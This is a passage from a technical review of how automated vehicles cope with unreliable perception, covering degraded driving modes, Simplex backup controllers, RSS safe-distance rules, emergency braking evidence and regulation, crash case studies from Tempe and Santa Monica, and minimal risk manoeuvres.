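Lane changes depend on the view to the rear. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) cites a requirement that a lane-change assistant on German motorways take account of vehicles approaching from behind in the next lane at least 5 metres per second faster than the car. A car whose rear sensor may be unreliable can't meet that requirement, but it can keep driving in its lane.

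The vehicle can also rely on another sensor, but this affects both how often it misses people and how often it brakes unnecessarily. In BMW's two-out-of-three example, suppose rain makes the best sensor useless and leaves the two with miss rates of 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the car still waits for two sensors to agree, it fails whenever either one misses the person, which happens about once in 200 encounters instead of once in 91,000. If it brakes when either one detects a person, it fails about once in 167,000 encounters, again assuming independent errors. That is a lower failure rate than with all three sensors voting, but a false detection by either sensor now triggers the brakes. Unnecessary braking is milder at lower speed, which is a good reason to combine the two measures. The substitute sensor must also be able to detect what the car needs to respond to. Lidar works in the dark but can't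 tell a red traffic light from a green one, so a car that has stopped relying on its cameras should avoid junctions with signals.

### Planning for every plausible reading

The restrictions so far apply to the whole drive. A planner can also be cautious about one object if the perception system passes on its uncertainty. Many systems pass on only the most likely label, which *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021) warns can be disastrous. If the camera in the umbrella case assigned a probability of 0.5 to "street furniture" and 0.4 to "pedestrian", the planner would receive only "street furniture", without the 40% chance that the shape is a person.

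One remedy is to plan with a set of possible scenes. Czarnecki, in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, builds on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for safe distances and right of way that takes perfect perception for granted. The extended version replaces each doubtful value with a range and each doubtful label with a broader class. An action then counts as safe only if it would be safe in every precise scene *s* that the imprecise scene *S* covers:

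Safe(S) = ⋂ Safe(s), for all s in S

If a detected object could be either a post or a person, the planner has to slow the vehicle down or move it over, because passing at 50 km/h with half a metre to spare is safe only if the object is a post.

This rule is often shortened to treating an unclear object as the most vulnerable thing it could be. That is usually right, but it can fail when no candidate is the worst case in every respect. Czarnecki's broader class "vulnerable road user", for example, covers both pedestrians and cyclists. In two seconds, a cyclist at 18 km/h travels 10 metres along the road, while a pedestrian can turn on the spot and step sideways. A plan that treats the object as a pedestrian may therefore leave too little room ahead of a cyclist. The full rule avoids this because it requires an action that is safe for both.

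The planner also doesn't need the same certainty about everything. In one of Czarnecki's examples, the system must determine whether something is blocking the lane with an error level of one in a billion, at all times. It has to tell a vehicle from a stationary obstacle only 90% of the time, with an error level of one in 10,000. The remaining 10% of the time, the car treats the object as an unknown obstruction and prepares to stop instead of following it.

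*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a way to score perception errors on the same principle. "Incurred severity" is the worst harm that could follow from the vehicle's action, minus the worst that could follow if it had perceived the scene correctly. By this measure, reporting the umbrella as "possibly a person" adds no severity if the planner responds as it would to a person. The vehicle does lose time, though, and Czarnecki concedes that cars under RSS drive more conservatively than people do, for instance when negotiating a merge.

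When positions and speeds are uncertain, the planner can use probability to set its safety margins. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) sets the margin so that the chance of needing a larger one stays below a fixed threshold. Suppose the error in a pedestrian's sideways position follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the threshold is one in 1,000. The car then adds 0.6 metres to its usual clearance. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, it adds 1.5 metres, or slows down if the street is too narrow. The calculated margin can be too small, because large errors are often more common in practice than a normal distribution predicts.

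All of this works only if the planner considers the correct reading. If the system drops every reading with a probability below 5%, and the model is so confident in a wrong reading that "person" falls below that threshold, the formula offers the person no protection.

### Keeping the option to stop

A planner can often wait before braking for the worst interpretation of what lies ahead, as long as it keeps a safe manoeuvre available. This avoids the slow progress that immediate braking would cause. In this approach, called contingency planning, the plan starts with one stretch that suits every interpretation and then branches. Suppose a dark shape in the lane 40 metres ahead could be a flattened box or a fallen cyclist. At 50 km/h, with the same delay and brakes as before, the car needs 20.7 metres to stop. It can therefore hold its speed for another 1.4 seconds, collecting 14 more images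 at 10 frames a second, before it must brake if the shape is still unclear.

Slowing gently at first gives the car more time to identify the shape. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it can wait 2.8 seconds before deciding whether to stop. By then it has slowed to 30 km/h and needs only 9.1 metres to stop. It also gets twice as many images, the last of them from much closer. If the shape turns out to be a box, the car has lost a second or two.

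A designer could also tell a learned planner when perception is poor and let it choose how cautiously to drive. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the driving simulator CARLA. Through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, agents were trained to drive 150 metres down a straight road behind other vehicles as fast as possible without colliding. The agents could only accelerate or brake. They saw the road from above, and in some runs the researchers erased vehicles from that view.

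An agent trained with correct perception always hit the vehicle in front when that vehicle was erased from its view. A second agent, trained with erased vehicles but no warning of them, drove defensively everywhere, and when a vehicle ahead was erased, it either crashed or waited until time ran out. A third agent, also trained with erased vehicles, received a signal identifying which ones were missing. It dropped back when the signal indicated a missing vehicle ahead and closed the gap when its view was correct, with some lag. It also braked less than the second agent.

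That behaviour is desirable, but when the kind of error varied, the informed agent completed only a third of its trials and travelled slightly less far than the uninformed one. The informed agent also received a perfect signal, which no real monitor provides. The result suggests that information about uncertainty changes how a learned planner drives without making it safe, which supports setting a fixed speed cap outside the planner.

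### Shrinking the operational design domain on the road

The system can be cautious about a particular object only if it has detected it. Restrictions on where and how fast the car may drive also protect people whom the model has missed. The conditions that call for these restrictions aren't always the ones that human drivers find difficult. Aniculaesei and colleagues cite an analysis of crash records by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in which automated vehicles had 5.25 times the accident rate of human drivers at dawn and dusk but did better than humans in rain.

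In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell proposes that the vehicle keep a working copy of its operational design domain and change it during the drive to match what its systems can still do. This restricted operational domain is a subset of the original. For example, if a car's domain covers town streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and at dusk, and its camera images start to lose contrast, the restricted domain could be town streets at up to 30 km/h without unprotected turns.

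*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes the parts of this design. Health monitors report the state of the car's subsystems to a manager, which works out the current restrictions. A separate monitor checks whether the car is within them, and a supervisor uses the result to choose a mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre. Colwell built a version for a research vehicle at the University of Waterloo, which showed that the design can run on a real car but didn't test whether it prevents harm. How the restrictions should feed into the driving algorithms remained future work.

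Restrictions worked out on the spot are hard to test in advance. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the UK Department for Transport, instead expects a system to have several predefined modes, each with its own operating domain, list of things the vehicle must be able to do, and minimum equipment list of subsystems that must be free of faults. A mode for heavy rain might require working radar and exclude roads above a certain speed limit. Engineers can then test each mode as they would a separate product.

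*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) goes further and limits the full domain to what the degraded mode can handle. Because a system can degrade anywhere, a car that couldn't handle a long tunnel in degraded mode shouldn't enter one even when it is working normally. This is safer than Colwell's scheme but excludes more roads.

Either way, the car should act before it reaches the boundary of its operational design domain. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) forecasts whether the road, the weather and the vehicle itself will stay within the domain, and issues a warning at one probability of leaving it and a critical alert at a higher one. At 50 km/h, a forecast of fog 200 metres ahead gives the car 14 seconds to slow down. The boundary can also be gradual. In *Operational Design Domain Monitoring with Uncertain Measurements*,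 Charmet, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2024) give current conditions a degree of membership in the domain, because measurements of things like rain are vague, and demonstrate this in simulation. A planner could lower the car's speed as the degree of membership falls, rather than suddenly at an arbitrary threshold.

*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety Based on Operational Design Domain Definition* (Jiang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applies the whole sequence to a lane-keeping system, from defining the domain through monitoring it to reducing the system's functions. Ferreira and Fallahi cite it as an example of how a domain's limits can become requirements for what the vehicle must still be able to do.

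Aniculaesei and colleagues tested a similar idea, intended for a self-driving delivery van, on a test track. Their system has four modes: full autonomous driving, limited autonomous driving, remote manual driving and emergency stop. One monitor counts lidar points in a zone ahead of the vehicle, and the size of the zone depends on speed and steering. Another monitor checks whether the camera image is sharp. If either check fails, the vehicle makes an emergency stop. A remote operator can then switch it to the limited mode, for instance to get past a dustbin on a narrow road.

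This degraded mode slows the vehicle but, unusually, also relaxes a safety rule by allowing a smaller safety distance. A human operator watches the video and can stop the vehicle. The operator's attention replaces part of the safety margin, so the mode's safety depends on that attention and on the data link. The formal verification of the mode logic assumes that delays in the link and the sensors are negligible.

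The tests were qualitative. A one-eighth-scale model car completed a delivery route in the laboratory, and a full-sized vehicle drove towards a stationary object at 5 to 20 metres per second. After adjustments, the system detected the object and requested an emergency stop "1 m before impact". Read literally, that is too late, because even at 5 metres per second, a car that brakes instantly at 7 metres per second squared needs 1.8 metres to stop. The trials show that the modes switch as designed, but not that they switch early enough. Aniculaesei and colleagues plan to let the vehicle switch directly to the limited mode and steer around an obstacle without stopping first.

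### Slow cars, mode changes and the way back

The usual objection to slowing down is that another driver may hit the car from behind. Aniculaesei and colleagues cite research in which automated vehicles hesitate at junctions, and say this hesitation can lead to rear-end and sideswipe collisions with human drivers. They also note that German law forbids needlessly slow driving on motorways.

The danger of being hit from behind when a car slows down depends on how much speed it loses. Suppose another car follows one second behind at 50 km/h, a gap of 13.9 metres. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes exactly as the car in front did. The gap shrinks by the loss of speed multiplied by the response time. If the front car slows to 40 km/h, the gap shrinks by 4.2 metres and the cars don't collide. If it brakes to a standstill, the driver behind would need a gap of at least 20.8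 metres, so the cars collide. Gentle slowing also lets the driver behind brake harder than the car in front.

The objection is stronger on a motorway. A car doing 80 km/h in traffic at 130 km/h is a hazard for as long as it stays there, because a driver behind it who looks away for five seconds gets 69 metres closer. A degraded car should move to the slowest lane while it can still change lanes safely, and leave at the next exit.

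Frequent mode changes add to the danger. If patchy fog triggers a mode change every ten seconds, the car repeatedly slows from 50 to 30 km/h and speeds up again, and each slowdown shortens the gap behind it by 8.3 metres. The car might also lose permission to change lanes while halfway across the line, so the rules must allow it to finish the manoeuvre or go back. The case against frequent switching is based on this kind of reasoning, not on crash data.

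A vehicle with several monitors switches driving modes more often. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a self-driving race car that runs three checks on its estimates of its own position and motion and follows the most cautious result. An emergency stop takes priority over a degraded mode, which has lower speed limits and keeps the car further from its physical limits, and the degraded mode takes priority over normal driving. This rule is sensible for safety, but the false alarms from all three checks add up. If each check raises ten false alarms an hour, all at different times, the car leaves normal driving 30 times an hour.

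The remedy is to make it harder to return to normal driving than to leave it. Xu and Sankar's warning works this way, with a lower threshold for switching off than for switching on. The car should also wait until the model's uncertainty has stayed low for some time before it speeds up. This adds little travel time, since a car that holds 30 km/h for an extra 20 seconds, where it could have driven at 50, arrives eight seconds later.

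The car should not speed up just because an alarm has ended. An object with a low confidence score may disappear from the detector's output altogether, which lowers the measured uncertainty just as the danger rises. The car should stay slow until it has identified the object or passed it. If the weather caused the alarm, the car should wait until its sensors have recovered, which may be some time after the rain stops. A blocked lens may not clear by itself. In the scenario that Aniculaesei and colleagues tested, somebody near the vehicle has to clean the camera, and the remote operator checks the live images before switching the van back to full autonomous driving.

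## What can emergency braking or a simpler controller do when the learned part is wrong?

A car in a degraded mode drives more cautiously, but its learned components usually still control it. If one of them issues a dangerous command or misses an obstacle, something else has to take over while there is still room to act. That can be a simpler controller that runs alongside the learned one for the whole trip, or an emergency brake that intervenes shortly before a collision.

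### The Simplex design

The usual arrangement for the simpler controller is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) divides it into four parts. The primary controller performs well but may be too complex to verify fully. A backup controller continuously computes a safe response. A monitor checks whether the vehicle is about to violate a safety limit, and the decision logic selects which controller's output reaches the brakes and steering.

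A car's learned planner might propose to hold 50 km/h. The decision logic works out where the car could be by the next check, and whether the backup could still bring it to safety from there. If it could, the planner's command goes through; otherwise, the backup brakes. However bad the planner is, it then can't cause a crash, provided that the other parts and their inputs are right. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same principle for learned controllers, with a backup that performs less well but behaves in ways engineers can analyse.

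The switch has to act before the car is in trouble, so engineers need to know which states the backup can still rescue. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) starts from the admissible states *A*, which satisfy every safety constraint. The recoverable states *R* are a subset of these. If the backup takes over in any recoverable state, all later states are recoverable too:

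x(0) ∈ R ⇒ x(t) ∈ R for all t ≥ 0, with R ⊆ A

A car doing 50 km/h ten metres from a wall is in an admissible state, because it hasn't hit anything, but not in a recoverable one.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state is just the distance *d* and the speed *v*. If the backup brakes in a straight line with deceleration *a* after a delay *t*, then

R = {(d, v) : d ≥ vt + v²/2a}

With the half-second delay and the 8 metres per second squared used earlier, the boundary at 50 km/h is 19 metres. Switching at 19 metres would be too late because the logic checks only at intervals. A common rule is to shrink *R* by a margin that covers the fastest possible change of state in one time step, and to switch as soon as the state is outside the smaller set. Suppose the logic checks every 0.1 seconds and the learned controller could be accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. By the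 next check, the car could be 1.4 metres closer and need 19.5 metres to stop, so the backup must take over at 20.9 metres.

Nobody can write the boundary down so simply for a real road with many other road users. One option is real-time reachability, in which the computer works out, within a fixed time limit, the states the vehicle could reach in the next moments. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) offers another, proving that engineers need not verify the backup in advance if the system checks its behaviour during operation. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding despite sometimes issuing unsafe commands. Checking the backup during operation matters for cars because "brake in your lane" is simple but not always safe, for instance on a level crossing.

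Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the traditional design never returns control to the learned controller, which for a car would end the trip at the first alarm. Their version can return control, and it also retrains the learned controller after an unsafe command. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also allows control to return once the system is safe and stable. Returning control seems reasonable in a car, but retraining on the road is harder to defend because it changes a component that engineers have already tested.

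### A distance rule as the check

For a car following another, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of formal driving rules mentioned in the previous section, supplies both the switching condition and the backup. It comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye. Their safe distance is the truck-following formula from the section on uncertain outputs in a different notation, with the rear car accelerating throughout its response time ρ before it brakes:

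d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max}

Here r and f mark the rear and front cars, a_acc is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b_min is the rear car's minimum braking, and b_max is the front car's maximum braking. The 2017 paper sets no values for these. If both cars drive at 50 km/h, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a_acc, b_min and b_max are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 17.3 metres.

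When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. It may accelerate up to the limit during its response time, but must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. In Simplex terms, the gaps of at least d_min are the recoverable states and the proper response is the backup controller. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) uses this pairing in an architecture in which braking starts when the car is about to violate the distance condition.

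Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car behaving this way never hits the one in front. Each dangerous period begins with a gap just large enough for the response to work and ends with either a safe gap or a stationary car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this result for cars travelling in the same direction with a formal proof, and also proves a result for cars driving towards each other in the same lane, where both must brake.

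The proof depends on the assumed values. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe distance in the example is 19.7 metres, and a car keeping 17.3 metres may crash. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would cover every case, but it would require a gap of 29.4 metres, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulation should set the values. They promise only that the car will not cause a crash. It could still be in one, for example if it is boxed in on a motorway and a neighbouring car swerves into it.

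### When both controllers get the same wrong picture

The larger problem is that all these proofs assume the car knows the true positions and speeds, when it has only estimates. Suppose the gap is 15 metres but the perception system reports 20. The distance check passes, because 20 is more than the required 17.3, and the backup stays idle. If the system misses the front car altogether, there is no distance to check. A verified backup that takes its list of objects from the same camera model as the planner therefore protects against planning errors but not against errors in that list.

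Other robots share this weakness. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) put a fixed safety check around a robot's learned planner that the planner cannot override. But they explicitly assume that the estimate of free space is as reliable as the sensor's specification, and they exclude blind spots from any guarantee.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundancy, so that at least two independent subsystems can detect any object. Their target is one fatality per billion hours of driving, which would take about a billion hours of data to test directly. They calculate that around 100,000 hours are enough with independent subsystems, because the probabilities of failure multiply. If two subsystems each fail once in about 32,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in a billion.

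That number is sensitive to shared failures. If just 1% of one subsystem's failures also affect the other, the joint rate is about 300 times too high. The camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues compared missed the same nearby objects more often than expected by chance. Using different sensors therefore isn't enough if both feed neural networks that learned from similar scenes, and the algorithms should differ too.

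### A second detector without machine learning

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) pairs a "mission layer" with a "safety layer". The mission layer is Apollo 5.0, a complete self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that uses neural networks for perception. The safety layer finds obstacles in lidar data by geometry alone.

A lidar sends out beams at several fixed angles, one above the other. On flat ground, the points where neighbouring beams land lie along a nearly horizontal line. When a beam hits something upright, the line to the next point tilts. If the angle changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm counts the point as part of an obstacle, without identifying what the obstacle is. For each obstacle, the safety layer then checks whether the neural network has also detected something there. If it hasn't, and the car and the obstacle could collide within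 the time the car needs to stop, the safety layer brakes.

Because the rule is explicit, Bansal and colleagues could calculate how tall an object must be for the algorithm to find it at a given distance, which nobody can do for a neural network. From that follows a maximum speed. If the algorithm is certain to find an obstacle in time to leave a stopping distance *D*, the deceleration is *a* and the computing delay is *L*, then

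v_safe = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the calculated speed is 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h), which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres.

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in simulation by placing a stationary vehicle in the car's path and deleting it from the neural network's output. At speeds below the limit, the results matched those of braking fully from the first moment, the best any system could do. Above the limit, there were more collisions than in that ideal case. They also ran the geometric detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, the robotaxi company. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, 7,402 passed an automatic comparison. Bansal and colleagues inspected the other 163 by hand and found no true misses, attributing them all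 to oversized labels or to an obstacle that the algorithm had split in two. That is encouraging, but they made this judgement themselves, and many of the 7,565 are the same few objects in successive frames.

The 64 km/h limit is also optimistic. In the paper's measurements, the safety layer's obstacle detector alone took up to 38 milliseconds, almost four times the assumed delay. That lowers the limit only slightly, but the formula also leaves out the time brakes need to build up force. With a total delay of half a second, the limit falls to 52 km/h.

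Weather is a more serious limit. The paper's rule of thumb is that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres, so haze would leave 10 metres and a maximum speed of about 44 km/h. Dense fog would leave one metre, and the method couldn't work at all because the lowest beam reaches the road 3.9 metres away.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a person who steps out in front of the car. It also covers only objects that the neural network has failed to report. In the umbrella case, the network reported an object but gave it the wrong label, so the safety layer would not correct the error. Bansal and colleagues chose missed obstacles because these recur in the investigated fatal crashes. They accept that the safety layer will release the brakes once the main system has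 detected an obstacle such as a deer, even if the car then hits it, because swerving or braking might cause something worse.

A detector that ignores what things are can also react to harmless objects. Czarnecki, whose research car also has a second path without machine learning, lists the "plastic bag" problem among its difficulties. A bag drifting across the road can look solid to a geometric detector. If the car brakes to a standstill for the bag, a vehicle following one second behind will probably hit the car, as the calculation in the previous section showed. The system could wait for the camera model to confirm that the object is solid, but that would let the learned model block the check on its own errors. A reasonable compromise is again to slow gently first, and to let the geometric detector trigger hard braking without confirmation only when time is running out.

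### Braking when it is too late to stop

Recoverable sets work best when the situation changes gradually. When a child runs out between parked cars, the state jumps from safe to unrecoverable between two checks, and no switching rule can prevent that. The car can still brake to reduce the impact speed. In Czarnecki's list of safety requirements, an automated vehicle must avoid a crash if possible, and otherwise reduce its severity if possible.

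Even brief braking can make a crash much less deadly. Braking at 8 metres per second squared for the last half-second before impact reduces the car's speed by 14 km/h. A car that would have struck a pedestrian at 50 km/h then strikes at 36 km/h, and on the injury curve from the previous section, the pedestrian's risk of death falls from 28% to 8%. Steering away might avoid the crash entirely, but it relies more on perception than braking in a straight line does, because the system must detect that the space beside the car is empty at a moment when its perception may be unreliable.

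In ordinary cars, automatic emergency braking (AEB) can act as a check on a driver-assistance system that has missed something. It tracks what is ahead with a camera, a radar or both, and divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to collision. As that time runs down, it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't react enough, it brakes. Designers make it brake late because a false activation at speed is dangerous and an attentive driver may be about to steer around the obstacle. If AEB uses the same camera and model as the driver-assistance system, it misses the same things.

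A car can also use the seconds before a crash to protect the people inside. Some cars have electric belt tensioners that pull occupants back into their seats when hard braking begins. Mercedes-Benz introduced such a system, Pre-Safe, in 2002. The motor can release the belt again, so a false alarm does little harm and the system can act on weak evidence. An airbag fires only once, with enough force to injure someone who is sitting badly, so the car normally waits for its crash sensors to register the impact. The perception system can help by estimating the direction and speed of the collision beforehand, but it would need to be very reliable before anyone let it fire the airbag on its own. These measures don't protect pedestrians, and they have no use in an empty robotaxi.

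### How much emergency braking helps

There is strong evidence that automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduces collisions with the rear of another vehicle. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared crash records and found that cars with AEB and a collision warning struck another vehicle from behind 50% less often than cars without them, and had 56% fewer such crashes with injuries. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with the US government, reported a similar reduction of 49% in 2025. The reduction grew from 46% in cars of model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% in those of 2021 to 2023.

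The benefit is smaller and less certain for pedestrians. Cicchino found in 2022 that AEB with pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% and pedestrian crashes with injuries by 30%, but she found no benefit in the dark without street lighting. The Partnership estimated a reduction of only 9% in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles.

All of these figures come from cars driven by people, and most of the errors that AEB corrected were human ones, such as looking away. An automated driving system doesn't look away, and its errors may occur in the same scenes where AEB is less reliable. The figures therefore show that late braking prevents many crashes, but not how many it would prevent when a learned model is at fault.

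In the United States, almost all new cars already have AEB, but its minimum performance is still in dispute. NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in May 2024 and estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. As amended that November in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the standard requires AEB, pedestrian AEB and a collision warning on all new light vehicles. According to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the system must intervene at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for a vehicle ahead and up to 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian. The standard requires the car to avoid contact with a vehicle ahead only at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), so at higher speeds the system may intervene without preventing a collision.

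The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, has asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. By April 2026, this case and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether the rule would take effect (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed to keep the rule but move the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. It explains in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that it proposed the delay because model year 2025 cars still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days, and the agency is also asking for data on false activations. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group that Perez quotes,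 calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd that the government is also speeding up the rollout of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking too.

Another federal rule governs the brakes. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles designed never to have a human driver, though they would still have to stop within the same distances. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) explains that this standard doesn't address whether the car applies its brakes appropriately in a given situation. A driverless car could therefore meet the standard even if its model fails to detect people.

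### Tempe, March 2018

The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car happened when no independent brake was available. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and published its report in 2019.

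| Time before impact | What the software took her for | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Continued at about 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | "Other" and vehicle, alternately | Continued |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Continued |
| 1.5 s | "Other", partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and waited |
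| 0.2 s | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, often a stationary one, while she walked steadily across the road. The system noticed the obstacle but lost track of its movement. Bansal and colleagues, less exactly, count the crash among those in which the system ignored an obstacle's existence. A check that tracked the physical object regardless of its label would have had a usable path from the start. The car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact and could have stopped in 38 metres, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared.

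Two design decisions then made things worse. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second after recognising an emergency, so that it could verify the danger or the human operator could take over. After that, the car was to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the force of the impact. If hard braking would not prevent the collision, the system was to alert the operator and slow the car gently.

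When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 69 km/h (43 mph). If it had begun braking 0.2 seconds later at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 39 km/h (24 mph) instead of about 63 km/h (39 mph). On the injury curve used above, that would have reduced her risk of death from 60% to 11%. She might also have got clear in the extra time.

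The Volvo had its own AEB, but it was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. In simulations Volvo ran for the investigation, the AEB avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest. The operator, who was supposed to be the backup, had been looking at a phone, and the NTSB named this as the probable cause. Uber later removed the pause, allowed hard braking when the car could not avoid a crash, and kept Volvo's AEB switched on.

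### Santa Monica, January 2026

In a more recent collision, emergency braking worked roughly as intended. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an empty Waymo car was driving past a queue of stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California, on the morning of 23 January. A nine-year-old got out of one of the vehicles and crossed quickly between it and the one in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but struck her with its front right side. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

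The NTSB has confirmed that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but it has not published an impact speed. Waymo, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026), said its system detected the child immediately and slowed the car to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. Waymo also said that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). If both figures are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it would have had at 14 mph.

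The comparison is sensitive to small changes in its assumptions. If the car and the imagined driver both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the whole difference between 6 and 14 mph comes from the car starting to brake about a quarter of a second sooner. The model also compares reactions "in the same situation", so it starts both at 17 mph and does not test whether a careful driver would have been going that fast.

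The speed was legal, since the limit was 25 mph and the school's 15 mph zone had ended about 12 metres before the point of impact. But NHTSA (2026), which opened an investigation five days after the crash, noted that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. If the car had still been driving at 15 mph when the child appeared at the same distance, the same braking would have stopped it before it reached her, because braking distance is proportional to the drop in squared speed and 17² − 6² is more than 15².

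## When must the vehicle stop, and where?

Emergency braking deals with one danger at a time. If the child in Santa Monica had crossed safely, the Waymo could have driven on. When driving on is itself the danger, for instance because the car's cameras cannot see or the fog is too thick for any of its degraded modes, the car has to end the trip by itself. It does this with a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a minimal risk condition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines this condition as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. A car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway can meet that definition, and so can one parked in a lay-by. The lay-by is usually much safer, but reaching it takes more driving with perception that may be unreliable.

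### What sets the manoeuvre off

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list 27 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre. Most arise inside the operational design domain, including a crash, a hardware fault, a lost radio link, flash ice, a local fog bank or an object on the road. Others arise at the limits of the domain, for example when sensors no longer provide reliable information. The rest are things the designers did not foresee or thought too unlikely to matter. They don't claim that the list is complete. The industry has not agreed on a list of reasons, so ISO 23793-1, the standard for these manoeuvres, does not cover the decision to start one (ISO, *Intelligent transport systems*, 2024).

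An uncertain model output rarely justifies ending the trip, because a needless stop in a live traffic lane is dangerous. Doubt that persists after the car has slowed, and that no degraded mode covers, would justify ending the trip. The EU rules make a similar distinction for cars that park themselves. Under an amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a car that recognises damage to itself must go directly to a minimal risk condition. A car that only appears to have left its domain, because of a brief positioning error, may continue once it has confirmed its location.

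If the design relies on a person in the driver's seat, the car normally issues a takeover request first and starts the manoeuvre only if nobody responds in time.

### Braking, signalling and standing still

UN Regulation No. 157, the older rule for automated lane keeping, tells the system to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared during the manoeuvre, though it allows harder braking after a severe failure. The same figure appears in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an amendment to the new global rules described below. (UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the work on vehicle rules.)

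The reason for braking gently is the traffic behind. Suppose a driver follows at the same speed, reacts after a time *τ* and then brakes at *b*, while the car in front brakes at a lower rate *a*. Until the two speeds match, the gap shrinks by

gap lost = ½aτ² × b / (b − a)

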